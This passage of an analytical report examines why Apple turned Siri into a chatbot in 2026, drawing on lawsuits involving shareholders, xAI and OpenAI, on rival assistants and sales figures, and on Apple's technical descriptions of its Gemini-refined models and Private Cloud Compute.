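The finding shows that Apple advertised Siri features before they were ready, which Apple had more or less admitted by delaying them. The list of features is more relevant to chatbots because it included ChatGPT, which Apple was promoting as a feature of its new phones before it had added it. Apple evidently thought that access to a chatbot, even another company's, would help sell the phones.

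### What shareholders say Apple knew

Shareholders also accuse Apple of misleading them. In a June 2025 complaint, described in a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac, investors led by Eric Tucker say Apple made them believe AI would be a key driver of iPhone 16 sales. The defendants include Tim Cook and two finance chiefs, one current and one former. The complaint covers potentially hundreds of billions of dollars in losses over the year to 9 June 2025. A pension fund sued the following month, adding claims about App Store commissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025).

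The Siri part of the dispute depends on what Apple knew when it announced the features. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reports that Apple asked a judge in February 2026 to dismiss the shareholders' case. Apple argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that two of the Siri features would take longer than expected, according to Reuters, as quoted by 9to5Mac. This agrees with Federighi's account, in which Apple had a working version before the announcement and expected to release it within a year. But this is an argument by Apple's lawyers that hasn't been tested at trial. In May 2026 The Next Web reported that Apple was still trying to have the case dismissed.

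If the case goes ahead, the shareholders could ask for internal documents about Siri's progress. Those might show whether Apple's engineers had warned executives about the problems, and perhaps whether anyone was already arguing for a different kind of Siri.

### Elon Musk's companies and the deal with OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, said Apple had refused its request to integrate Grok, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). xAI also accused Apple of holding back competing chatbots in the App Store. ChatGPT's place in Siri could give OpenAI valuable data that Grok couldn't get, according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they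 are stifling AI competition*.

In reply to xAI's lawsuit, Apple's lawyers told the court on 30 September that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) reports that they also called the claims "speculation on top of speculation". Apple and OpenAI later argued that no exclusive deal stopped Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri.

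Apple was still telling a court that it planned to offer other companies' chatbots around the time its employees were, according to Bloomberg's sources, testing one of its own. Apple could build a chatbot and still let people use others. It also had good reason to stress the partnerships in its filing, since it was accused of shutting out OpenAI's competitors.

Judge Mark Pittman let the case continue in November 2025 but said his order was not a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. On 14 September 2026, the day Apple began releasing Siri AI, Musk's companies announced they had resolved their claims against Apple, as Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports. They kept their claims against OpenAI, according to Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms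 disclosed* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused to let even OpenAI see the settlement, finding it irrelevant to the remaining case. We therefore can't tell whether Apple paid anything or offered Grok a place in Siri. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters.

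### OpenAI's complaint that few people used ChatGPT in Siri

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favour before the trial. Mendes (2026) describes the filing, which the Financial Times had reported first, in *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*. OpenAI said ChatGPT in Siri was "dramatically underperforming" by the time Musk's companies sued in August 2025. It also said Apple Intelligence as a whole had seen "minimal usage", according to TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

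OpenAI has a reason to say that few people used ChatGPT through Siri, because a deal that hardly anyone used makes a poor basis for a monopoly. Homola's *Propadák jako alibi?* (2026) also points out that the key figures are blacked out. The claim of minimal usage is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's finding that 80% of eligible iPhone owners had used Apple Intelligence, unless many of them had only tried it once or twice. But OpenAI's disappointment doesn't seem to have been invented for the trial. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) notes that the deal had gone badly enough for OpenAI to consider suing Apple.

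If OpenAI is right, Apple's arrangement for open-ended questions was already failing in the summer when Greg Joswiak defended it as a way to give users a chatbot. That could have been a reason for or against building a chatbot into Siri, because low usage alone doesn't show why usage was low. People may not have wanted a chatbot in Siri, which would have made building one a risk. Or they may have wanted one but found it easier to open ChatGPT's own app than to go through Siri, in which case a Siri that could answer directly was a sensible remedy.

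Homola also reports that OpenAI wanted two years of exclusivity and Apple refused. This supports Apple's statement to the court that it had no exclusive deal, and fits Evans's earlier view that Apple treated OpenAI as an interchangeable supplier. Apple kept other options, including replacing ChatGPT's answers with its own.

### Apple and OpenAI in court

Apple and OpenAI had gone from partners to opponents by 2026. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) traces the first signs of division to May 2025, when OpenAI bought io, former Apple designer Jony Ive's device start-up, for $6.4 billion. That same month, Cue told the court that people might one day not need an iPhone. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that the company and two of its employees had stolen trade secrets and engaged in a "pattern of misconduct", according to CBS News' *Apple sues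 OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT maker of stealing trade secrets*.

The lawsuit publicly confirmed the hostility Gurman had described in January. But it came a month after Apple announced Siri AI, so it can't have prompted Apple's decision to build the chatbot. OpenAI's purchase of io is better evidence for a defensive motive, because it happened before Apple settled on a chatbot and gave Apple a reason not to depend on OpenAI for part of Siri.

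The trade secrets case remains unresolved. In October 2026 OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI product and given the information to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

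## What usage, rivals' products and sales figures show

When Gurman reported Apple's chatbot plan in January 2026, he attributed it to competition from ChatGPT, the AI built into other companies' phones and OpenAI's planned devices. Outsiders can check much of this without knowing what Apple's executives were thinking. They can also check Apple's sales, which should have been weaker if customers were leaving for better assistants.

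### How many people use the rivals

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million two years later, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a company-wide total of 1.2 billion users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had gained 350 million users in a year and passed 1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

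| Service | Date | Users | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 | 100 million | Week |
| ChatGPT | October 2025 | Over 800 million | Week |
| OpenAI, all products | September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Week |
| Gemini app | October 2025 | 650 million | Month |
| Gemini app | October 2026 | Over 1 billion | Month |

OpenAI counts everyone who used its products at least once in a week, while Google counts everyone who used Gemini at least once in a month. A billion monthly Gemini users could therefore mean anything from about 250 million in an average week, if everyone came once in a four-week month, to a billion, if everyone came every week. OpenAI's monthly total must be at least as high as its weekly total of 1.2 billion, so OpenAI is almost certainly ahead. Both services grew by roughly half in the last year shown.

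If ChatGPT grew at a steady rate between 2023 and October 2025, it had more than 500 million weekly users by June 2025, when Craig Federighi said that a chatbot had never been Apple's goal. Pressure on Apple built throughout this period, and these figures show no turning point in the second half of 2025.

They also don't show how many of these people own iPhones, or whether they stopped using any Apple product or service in favor of a chatbot. Someone who uses ChatGPT on an iPhone is still Apple's customer, and Apple takes a commission on many subscriptions bought through iPhone apps. Chatbot users aren't necessarily loyal, either. In a readers' poll that Android Authority ran alongside Horne's *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026), 59% of the 531 votes came from people who said they had left ChatGPT for another assistant. The question probably attracted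 people who had left, so the percentage means little. But changing chatbots takes only a few minutes, so Apple could still hope to win people over even if it was years late.

Anthropic's Claude is hard to compare with the other products in this table because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and programmers, and many people use Claude inside another company's product without being counted as Claude users. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) puts Apple's value at $4.9 trillion, so Anthropic was worth more than a third as much. But Claude's success is a weaker reason to change Siri than ChatGPT's, because a company that buys Claude to write software isn't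 choosing it over a phone assistant.

### Assistants built into other devices

An assistant built into a rival's operating system is a bigger problem for Apple than a popular chatbot app. Google can let Gemini see the screen and work in other apps on Android phones, but only Apple can give an assistant that much access on an iPhone. Anyone with an iPhone who wants everything Gemini can do on Google's Pixel has to switch phones.

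Google made Gemini the default assistant on the Pixel 9 in August 2024. By mid-2025, Android users could hold long spoken conversations with it and show it their screen or camera view as they talked. On Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, holding down the side button opens Gemini, which can handle some requests that involve two apps, such as finding a team's fixtures and adding them to the calendar. Apple had already promised similar abilities for the personalised Siri, but soon after the S25's release it announced a delay.

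Chinese phone makers, including Xiaomi, Oppo, Honor and Huawei, had also rebuilt their assistants around language models. In December 2025 ZTE sold a trial phone on which Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, could tap through other companies' apps. Several of the apps' owners soon blocked it. The phone suggested where assistants might be going, though it was not a finished rival to the iPhone.

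In spring 2025, Amazon began giving US customers early access to Alexa+, a conversational version of its assistant. Amazon doesn't sell a phone, so Alexa+ competes with Siri mainly in the home.

Rivals had moved first by January 2026, as Gurman said. But Gemini had already been the default on Google's phones for ten months when Federighi and Greg Joswiak gave their 2025 interviews. If a rival's built-in chatbot was enough to change Apple's mind, Apple had good reason to change it sooner. Businessweek's sources said some executives were already pressing for a ChatGPT competitor in spring 2025, and the rival phones help explain why.

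### OpenAI's plans for life after the iPhone

OpenAI had the most popular chatbot and didn't want to keep depending on other companies' phones. Gurman wrote in January that it hoped to turn ChatGPT into an AI operating system. The owner of an operating system decides what people see first on a device and can take a share of what they spend there. If people got used to asking ChatGPT to find a song or book a hotel, they would care less about which phone they had and which apps it offered. In October 2025, OpenAI started letting companies such as Spotify and Booking.com offer apps inside ChatGPT conversations.

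OpenAI was also hiring people who had designed Apple's products. In 2025 it bought io, a start-up that Jony Ive had founded with Evans Hankey, his successor as Apple's head of industrial design, and Tang Tan, who had overseen the design of the iPhone and Apple Watch. By July 2026 more than 400 former Apple employees had joined OpenAI, according to *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026). One of them, Paul Meade, ran Apple's work on smart glasses until June.

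Apple could do little about the hiring itself. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that recruiting hundreds of a competitor's staff isn't illegal in California, but that taking confidential documents could be.

OpenAI's products were much less of a threat. People familiar with the matter told Gurman that io had little beyond concepts and early prototypes when OpenAI bought it, and that OpenAI was still struggling to choose a product strategy. If Apple decided to build a chatbot in late 2025, as the reporting suggests, it was responding to what OpenAI might sell in the future.

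Later reports describe a modest first product from OpenAI. In February 2026 The Information reported that the company was developing a speaker with a camera, due in early 2027, as well as a lamp, and was considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Bloomberg reported in July that the speaker would have no screen and people could move it around the house. It might use cameras, other sensors and personal data to offer help unasked. Bloomberg has since called it doughnut-shaped and put the price above $300, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Wallace (2026), in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, concluded that it threatens Amazon's speakers more than the iPhone.

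A phone would be different, but the evidence that OpenAI is planning one is weak. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, reported in late April 2026 that OpenAI was planning a smartphone for mass production in 2028, with shipments of 300 to 400 million a year. On 5 May he moved production forward to early 2027 and said that one of the two chip designers might have dropped out. Fortune (2026) notes that neither chip company confirmed the first report. Kuo's sales projection would put OpenAI, which has never sold a phone, level with Apple, and his schedule is hard to rely on because it changed by about a year within days. But Gurman's sources also said in July that OpenAI was working on a replacement for the smartphone, so the ambition is probably real.

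Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI could slow all of this down. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's secrets, and by November Apple was saying that a court had ordered OpenAI to stop using them. According to *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026), OpenAI then countersued, accusing Apple of pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI and of using employment restrictions to keep it from hiring engineers. Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its lawsuit.

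Most of the recruits came from Apple's hardware engineering division, so the hiring is better evidence of a contest over devices than over chatbots. A chatbot in Siri wouldn't help Apple keep a battery engineer, but it might help Apple's own devices. According to Gurman, Apple was developing glasses, AirPods with cameras and new products for the home. People can't do much by tapping on any of these, so they need an assistant that understands ordinary speech and can take a follow-up question. Apple has since released the home products, and Herrera writes that it presents Siri AI as central to them. Apple may therefore have wanted a conversational Siri partly to sell new kinds of hardware, regardless of what OpenAI was doing.

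### A record year without a chatbot

Apple's revenue showed no sign that iPhone owners were leaving because Siri couldn't chat. According to AppleInsider, revenue was $391 billion in fiscal 2024 and $416.2 billion in fiscal 2025, an increase of about 6%. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 September, Apple (2026) reported a record $479 billion. That was 15% more than the year before, and profit rose 18% to $132 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Siri AI was available for only the last 13 days of that fiscal year, as a beta in English.

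The announcement of Siri AI in June can't have started the growth either. In July Apple (2026) reported that revenue had risen 16% in the June quarter. Subtracting that quarter and the next from the annual totals shows that revenue also rose about 16% in the six months to March, before Apple had publicly mentioned a Siri app. Growth slowed to 12% in the quarter when Siri AI came out.

Apple raised prices. Memory chips had become much more expensive, and the Wall Street Journal credited higher prices with much of the September quarter's revenue growth, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the results (Parekh, 2026). Apple no longer publishes the number of iPhones it sells, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the growth came from higher prices and how much from selling more.

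Higher prices probably don't fully explain Apple's strong iPhone sales. Apple says that more people upgraded their iPhones than in any previous September quarter, and that the number of its devices in use reached a new high. Its finance chief called it the best iPhone year in every region (Tsai, 2026, *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results*). Apple would find it hard to charge customers more if they were leaving for better assistants.

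Apple's revenue in Greater China, which in its accounts includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, rose 28% over the fiscal year to $82.4 billion, faster than in any other region, according to Parekh. If the lack of a chatbot reduced Apple's sales anywhere, it should have been there, because Apple Intelligence wasn't yet available in mainland China in January 2026, while local phone makers were building conversational AI into their own products.

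Some of that growth was recovery, because Apple's sales in the region had fallen in each of the previous two years. A popular phone can also make up for a weak assistant. The growth shows that Apple could regain ground in a market full of AI phones while offering hardly any AI of its own, but it doesn't prove that Chinese buyers are indifferent to AI.

The damage might have appeared in services revenue before iPhone sales, because services include Google's payments for searches in Safari, where Eddy Cue had testified that searches were falling. Services revenue grew 10% in the September quarter, its slowest growth since 2022, to a record $31.6 billion. Apple blamed exchange rates for most of the slowdown, along with weaker mobile gaming and a US court ruling on payments made outside its App Store. It didn't list chatbots as a cause, and the services total is too broad to show whether they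 played a small part.

### Whether AI sells phones

Surveys suggest that few people choose a phone for its AI. In the CNET survey from May 2025, 11% of US smartphone owners said they would upgrade to get AI features. Still, PhoneArena puts Apple's iPhone sales in fiscal 2025 at $209.59 billion, and 11% of that is about $23 billion. Not all of that amount depended on AI, because many of those people would have bought a new iPhone anyway when the old one wore out.

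The question also didn't measure what Apple feared, which was iPhone owners switching to another make for a better assistant. Switching is a bigger step than upgrading, and it means giving up apps, accessories and iMessage. "AI features" also covers photo editing and notification summaries as well as conversation, so someone who saw no point in custom emoji might still have wanted a Siri that could hold a conversation. A useful survey would ask people who had recently left the iPhone why they switched. The CNET figures show only that AI in general wasn't leading many people to buy new phones in 2025.

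Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with the personalised Siri, as though AI could sell phones, but the feature arrived late. iPhone revenue still rose 4.2% in fiscal 2025, the year most of those phones went on sale. Some buyers were evidently disappointed, but too few stayed away or sought refunds to push sales down.

### What investors thought of the January report

Apple's shares rose by as much as 1.7% on 21 January 2026, when Bloomberg published its report on Campos. The rise is very weak evidence that investors wanted a chatbot.

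The 1.7% was the gain at the day's high, not at the close. Apple's shares often move that much in a day, and a rise means little until one subtracts the market's overall movement. Alphabet's shares were up 2.6% that afternoon, so either investors thought the news was better for Apple's supplier than for Apple, or something else was lifting both companies. Even the part of the gain that came from the report wouldn't show what investors liked about it. The report also described a more capable Google model and gave a release date for a Siri that could finally use personal data, and either would have pleased investors who had no interest in a chatbot.

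Apple's shares moved more over the price of memory. The shares fell by as much as 4% after the company forecast lower profit margins in November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Parekh cites.

The January rise in Apple's shares came after the company had made its plan, so it can't have influenced the decision. Executives may well have expected investors to welcome a chatbot, since the shares had risen the previous June on news that Apple might use another company's model in Siri. But the June rise was a sign of pressure to improve Apple's AI, which the company could have done in several ways.

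### The fear of later losses

Apple's executives may have been worried despite these healthy sales figures. People keep a phone for years, and an iPhone owner who comes to rely on ChatGPT in 2025 may not be tempted by another company's device until 2028. By the time lost sales appeared in Apple's results, it would be late to start building an assistant. Cue's warning that people might not need an iPhone in ten years was about this sort of delay.

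The argument is reasonable, but no sales figure could count against it. Falling sales would have shown that Apple needed a chatbot, while rising sales can be explained by saying that the losses haven't happened yet. Support for the argument has to come from evidence of what Apple's leaders feared, such as Cue's remarks in court and in private.

If Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year, as Bloomberg reported, the fee is less than 1% of Apple's profit for fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2025, Apple kept about 47 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of what it sold. At that rate, losing 1% of iPhone sales would cost it just under $1 billion a year, roughly the same as the reported fee. The full cost of Siri AI is higher, since it also includes servers and engineers, but Apple could still sensibly have paid for a chatbot as insurance against a loss of sales it thought unlikely.

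Building a chatbot into Siri may not protect Apple from the threat that worries investors now. Gene Munster, who invests in Apple, wrote after the November results that personalised agents are "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". He meant assistants, like those Meta and others have released, that shop, check bank statements and do other jobs on their own. When analysts asked about such agents, John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, said that Siri was "primarily request-based today", according to Herrera. He called agents promising but said that users must understand what access they are granting.

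In 2025, the visible threat to Apple was that people were taking their questions to ChatGPT, and a Siri that can chat helps with that. If the greater risk is an agent that does people's errands on any device, Apple needs Siri to work inside apps, a feature it promised in 2024, before it planned a chatbot.

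## What Apple's technical documents show

In June 2026, Apple used its developer conference and two long articles by its engineers to explain how the new Siri works. Apple doesn't discuss its motives there, but the technical details help test one explanation for its change of course, which is that it had wanted a conversational Siri for some time and had to wait for a good enough language model.

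### From the potluck to the drinks

Mike Rockwell's demonstration at the press session consisted of asking what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch and which drinks would go with the food. Together with the keynote and Apple's announcement, Tom's Guide's account of the demonstration describes most of the steps in answering such questions.

1. The first question goes to the system orchestrator, software on the device that coordinates Siri's abilities. This question needs the user's messages.
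2. Siri searches Spotlight's index, a catalogue of the user's content that the device builds for itself. Apple calls the index semantic, which generally means that it can match text by meaning. A friend who wrote "I'll make my lasagne" used neither "potluck" nor "bringing", so a search for those words would miss the message.
3. A language model reads the messages that the search found and writes out who is bringing what.
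4. The second question doesn't name any food, so Siri has to carry the list over from its first answer. It then gets information from Apple's World Knowledge Service, which draws on the web, and a model writes the reply.

The index has to be up to date for this to work, since a friend may have offered the lasagne five minutes ago. In *Apple WWDC 2026 June 8* (2026), a transcript of the keynote, Apple says it rebuilt the index for iOS 27 and that the index now adds new content almost immediately.

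If the user then wants something done, Siri also needs the app toolbox, which MacRumors describes as identifying the app tools that might help with a request. In the keynote, Rockwell demonstrated this by asking about a concert. Siri gave him the date and explained that tickets would be allocated by lottery, and he said, "Remind me to sign up when the lottery opens." Siri had to find the tool that creates reminders and work out what "the lottery" meant from an answer it had just taken from the web. In the design Apple abandoned in 2025, that sort of detail could be lost in passing from one system to another.

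Apple says the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device. That covers the search through a user's messages, but not necessarily what happens to the results. Federighi said in the keynote that Siri can fetch information from the web and then use Private Cloud Compute to generate an answer, and one of his examples was brainstorming for a party. To suggest drinks to go with lasagne, a server has to receive the word "lasagne", so some of what Siri finds in the messages presumably leaves the phone.

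Apple gives less detail about how Siri chooses a model. According to The Next Web, simple tasks stay on the device, moderately complex ones go to Apple's servers, and the most complex reasoning goes to Google Cloud. The drinks question probably goes to Apple's servers, because Apple reserves its largest model for more demanding work. The phone may have handled the first question by itself, but Apple hasn't said so.

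### The five models

Apple's research article on the third generation of Apple Foundation Models describes five models and where each runs. Apple gives sizes only for the two that run on customers' devices.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion, all active | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer, more powerful devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices, dictation |
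| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's own chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Not disclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's own chips, in Private Cloud Compute | Not disclosed | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, in Private Cloud Compute | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning, tasks that need tools |

Journalists have sometimes confused the five models. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as custom-built for Apple hardware, but it is the only one of the five that runs on another company's chips.

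Core Advanced is the most unusual of the models, but Siri can hold a conversation without it. Among the iPhones on sale in June, only the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models could run it. Siri AI also works on the iPhone 15 Pro and every iPhone 16, which use the 3-billion-parameter model and the servers instead. These phones get the Siri app but not the new voices or the more accurate dictation.

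*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) quotes Apple's 2025 description of the earlier on-device model as "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". Apple still advises app developers not to use the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. The server models therefore matter most for open-ended conversation.

### A large model in a small memory

A language model's parameters, or weights, normally have to be in a device's working memory while the model runs. Twenty billion of them at 16 bits each, a common format, would need 40 gigabytes. The iPads and Macs that can run Core Advanced start at 12 gigabytes of memory, which the model has to share with open apps.

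Apple's solution is to keep the full model in flash storage, where a device keeps its photos and apps, and to copy only part of it into memory. Most of the model consists of "experts", blocks of weights that the model can switch on or off. A small component reads the user's prompt and picks which experts to load. These run with a large set of shared experts that stay active for every prompt, and together they work as an ordinary, much smaller model. The method builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique Apple's researchers developed to leave out the parts of a network that aren't needed for a particular instruction.

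*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls Apple's design a variation on a common kind of model, one built from experts. Such models usually choose experts again for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Flash storage is too slow to load new experts that often. If each choice required loading a quarter of a gigabyte of weights and the device read 2.5 gigabytes a second, loading would take a tenth of a second, so the model could write at most ten tokens a second. Core Advanced instead chooses experts for the whole prompt and revises the choice from time to time. If it chose again every 32 tokens, the same loading would add an average of about 3 milliseconds per token.

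Julien Simon found that 32 tokens is roughly the real interval. He measured the model on a MacBook Pro in October by watching which parts of its file the computer read and how much memory and power it used, without opening the model itself. The file was 4.95 gigabytes, or about two bits per parameter, so Apple has also compressed the weights heavily. Two seconds after a long request, Apple's software held 2.0 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), about a third of it for safety models that run alongside the main one. A comparable open model, run in the usual way, held about 15 gibibytes.

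Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use, and its published tests of speech and dictation used 1 billion. The model's total of 20 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much computing goes into a reply. *Paging the Experts* (2026), a paper on running another model from an iPhone's flash storage, similarly argues that total size, the arithmetic done by active parameters, and the movement of data should be considered separately for models of this kind.

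Apple can fairly claim much of this impressive engineering as its own. But the work mostly improves Siri's voice and dictation, so it doesn't explain why Siri became a chatbot.

### What Google contributed

Apple and Google announced their partnership in a joint statement on 12 January 2026, nine days before Bloomberg reported on Campos. They said the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. According to the statement, Apple had concluded after careful evaluation that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. The companies mentioned a more personalised Siri due that year but did not mention a chatbot.

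By June Apple's wording had changed. Federighi said in the keynote that Apple had created its new models with Google by "leveraging the technologies behind their Gemini family of models". In its research article, Apple describes them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and doesn't mention Gemini. Federighi gave the most specific description in a press session where, according to 9to5Mac, he said that the four models made for Apple's chips were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

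In distillation, engineers give a strong model many prompts, collect its replies and train a second model to produce similar ones. If they can also see the probability that the stronger model gave to each possible next token, the second model can learn more from each example. The second model may pick up much of the stronger model's skill while being far smaller, and it contains none of the stronger model's weights.

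Federighi also said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He said Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers and none of the code in Google's apps, and that Google Search isn't the basis of Siri's knowledge. Apple built its own service for that, and it runs in Private Cloud Compute, according to Newsquawk's *Apple (AAPL) Software Chief says it does not use Google Search*.

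He added that Apple doesn't use "the infrastructure and means" by which Google deploys models to customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). AFM 3 Cloud Pro does run in Google's data centres, so he must have meant the systems through which Google offers Gemini, rather than Google's buildings and machines.

These denials rule out a Siri that simply forwards questions to Gemini, as the 2024 version forwarded them to ChatGPT, but Siri could still use models descended from Gemini, as the January statement seemed to promise. People often say Siri is "powered by Gemini", which could mean either arrangement.

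| What "powered by Gemini" could mean | Whether it is true |
|---|---|
| Siri passes questions to Google's Gemini assistant | No, according to Apple |
| Siri runs the same models as Google's customers use | No, according to Apple |
| Apple refined its models on Gemini's outputs | Yes, for the four that run on Apple's chips |
| Apple started from Gemini's own weights | Unknown |
| Google's data centres handle some of Siri's requests | Yes, those that go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro |

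Outsiders have guessed at how Apple's models relate to Gemini. 9to5Mac thought Apple had probably started from Gemini's models, then rebuilt and retrained them. Willison wrote that Apple was licensing "a custom Gemini-derived model". MacStories insisted that the cloud models weren't Gemini models, but guessed which version of Gemini each was based on.

The technical evidence is mixed on whether Apple built its new models from Gemini. Apple says that AFM 3 Cloud uses an improved form of the architecture it introduced for its server model in 2025. Weights trained for one architecture can't simply be loaded into another, so AFM 3 Cloud is unlikely to be a straight copy of Gemini. But Apple also says that all its new models "shared a common initial foundation" before taking on separate architectures, and it doesn't say where that foundation came from.

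Simon found one measurable trace of Google. Core Advanced divides text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. A shared vocabulary makes distillation easier, because engineers can compare the two models' probabilities token by token. A shared vocabulary would also be likely if Apple had started from a Google model.

Federighi's remark about refinement covered only the four models on Apple's chips. It didn't cover AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five and the one for which a close relationship to Gemini would matter most. The price Bloomberg reported, about $1 billion a year, could be for anything from Gemini's outputs to a custom model, so it doesn't show how close that relationship is either.

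Google's technology clearly improved Siri, whichever way Apple used it. But "powered by Gemini" doesn't mean that Google chose what Siri became. Google also supplied technology for Apple's photo editing and dictation, but it didn't decide that iPhones should take dictation.

### Private Cloud Compute outside Apple's data centres

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that customers wouldn't have to take the company's word about what happens to their data. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks cryptographic evidence of what software the server is running, a process called attestation. It then encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it. The server works out a reply, encrypts it for the phone and discards the data.

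The system has had the same five requirements since 2024:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees are ones that the technology itself imposes, rather than a company's policy.
- No privileged runtime access means that even Apple's own engineers have no special way into a running server.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the system as a whole.
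- Verifiable transparency lets outside researchers check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

These requirements were easier to meet when Apple owned the data centres and designed the chips. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple relies on Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and NVIDIA hardware offers confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts data while a program is using it, so the data centre's operator can't read it. NVIDIA says its chips are from the Blackwell generation.

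Apple doesn't rely on those protections alone, because researchers have sometimes found ways around such hardware. It requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on the machines, from the lowest level up. It also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, to make it harder for anyone to slip in a tampered machine. At least two independent suppliers have to vouch for the software where a compromised component could leak user data. Apple's devices trust only Apple-approved software, even on Google's servers.

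Google describes its role in similar terms. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies built the serving platform together, and Google Cloud adds that the software hosting it is open source. Both companies have an interest in reassuring people, but researchers can test some of their claims. Apple promised to publish the programs that run on the servers and to give researchers access to live machines through its bug bounty programme.

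Not all of the protections were in place when Apple announced them. Its engineers wrote that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was keeping its own servers running in parallel, and that neither company had disclosed which of Google's regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had booked.

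The Siri app can save conversations without Apple's servers storing them because Apple keeps the history on the user's devices, which share it through iCloud. "They're never stored," Federighi said of users' requests to the servers, according to *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026). When the user asks a follow-up question, the device can send the relevant part of the earlier conversation along with it, so the server doesn't need to keep a copy.

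Privacy didn't make a chatbot impossible before 2026, because Apple had servers that kept no data in 2024 and already synced people's notes and messages between devices. Privacy may still have slowed Apple down by ruling out an ordinary contract for another company's chatbot, under which Siri would send every question to that company's servers. Apple could use another company's model only once that company had agreed to let Apple run it within Private Cloud Compute.

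### How much better the new models are

Apple's research article is also the main source on how good the models are. Apple had its own graders compare replies from the new models with replies from their 2025 predecessors. On text prompts, the graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud 64.7% of the time and the older server model 8.7% of the time, and had no preference on the remaining 26.6%.

| Comparison with the 2025 model | New model preferred | Old model preferred | No preference | New model's share where graders chose |
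|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
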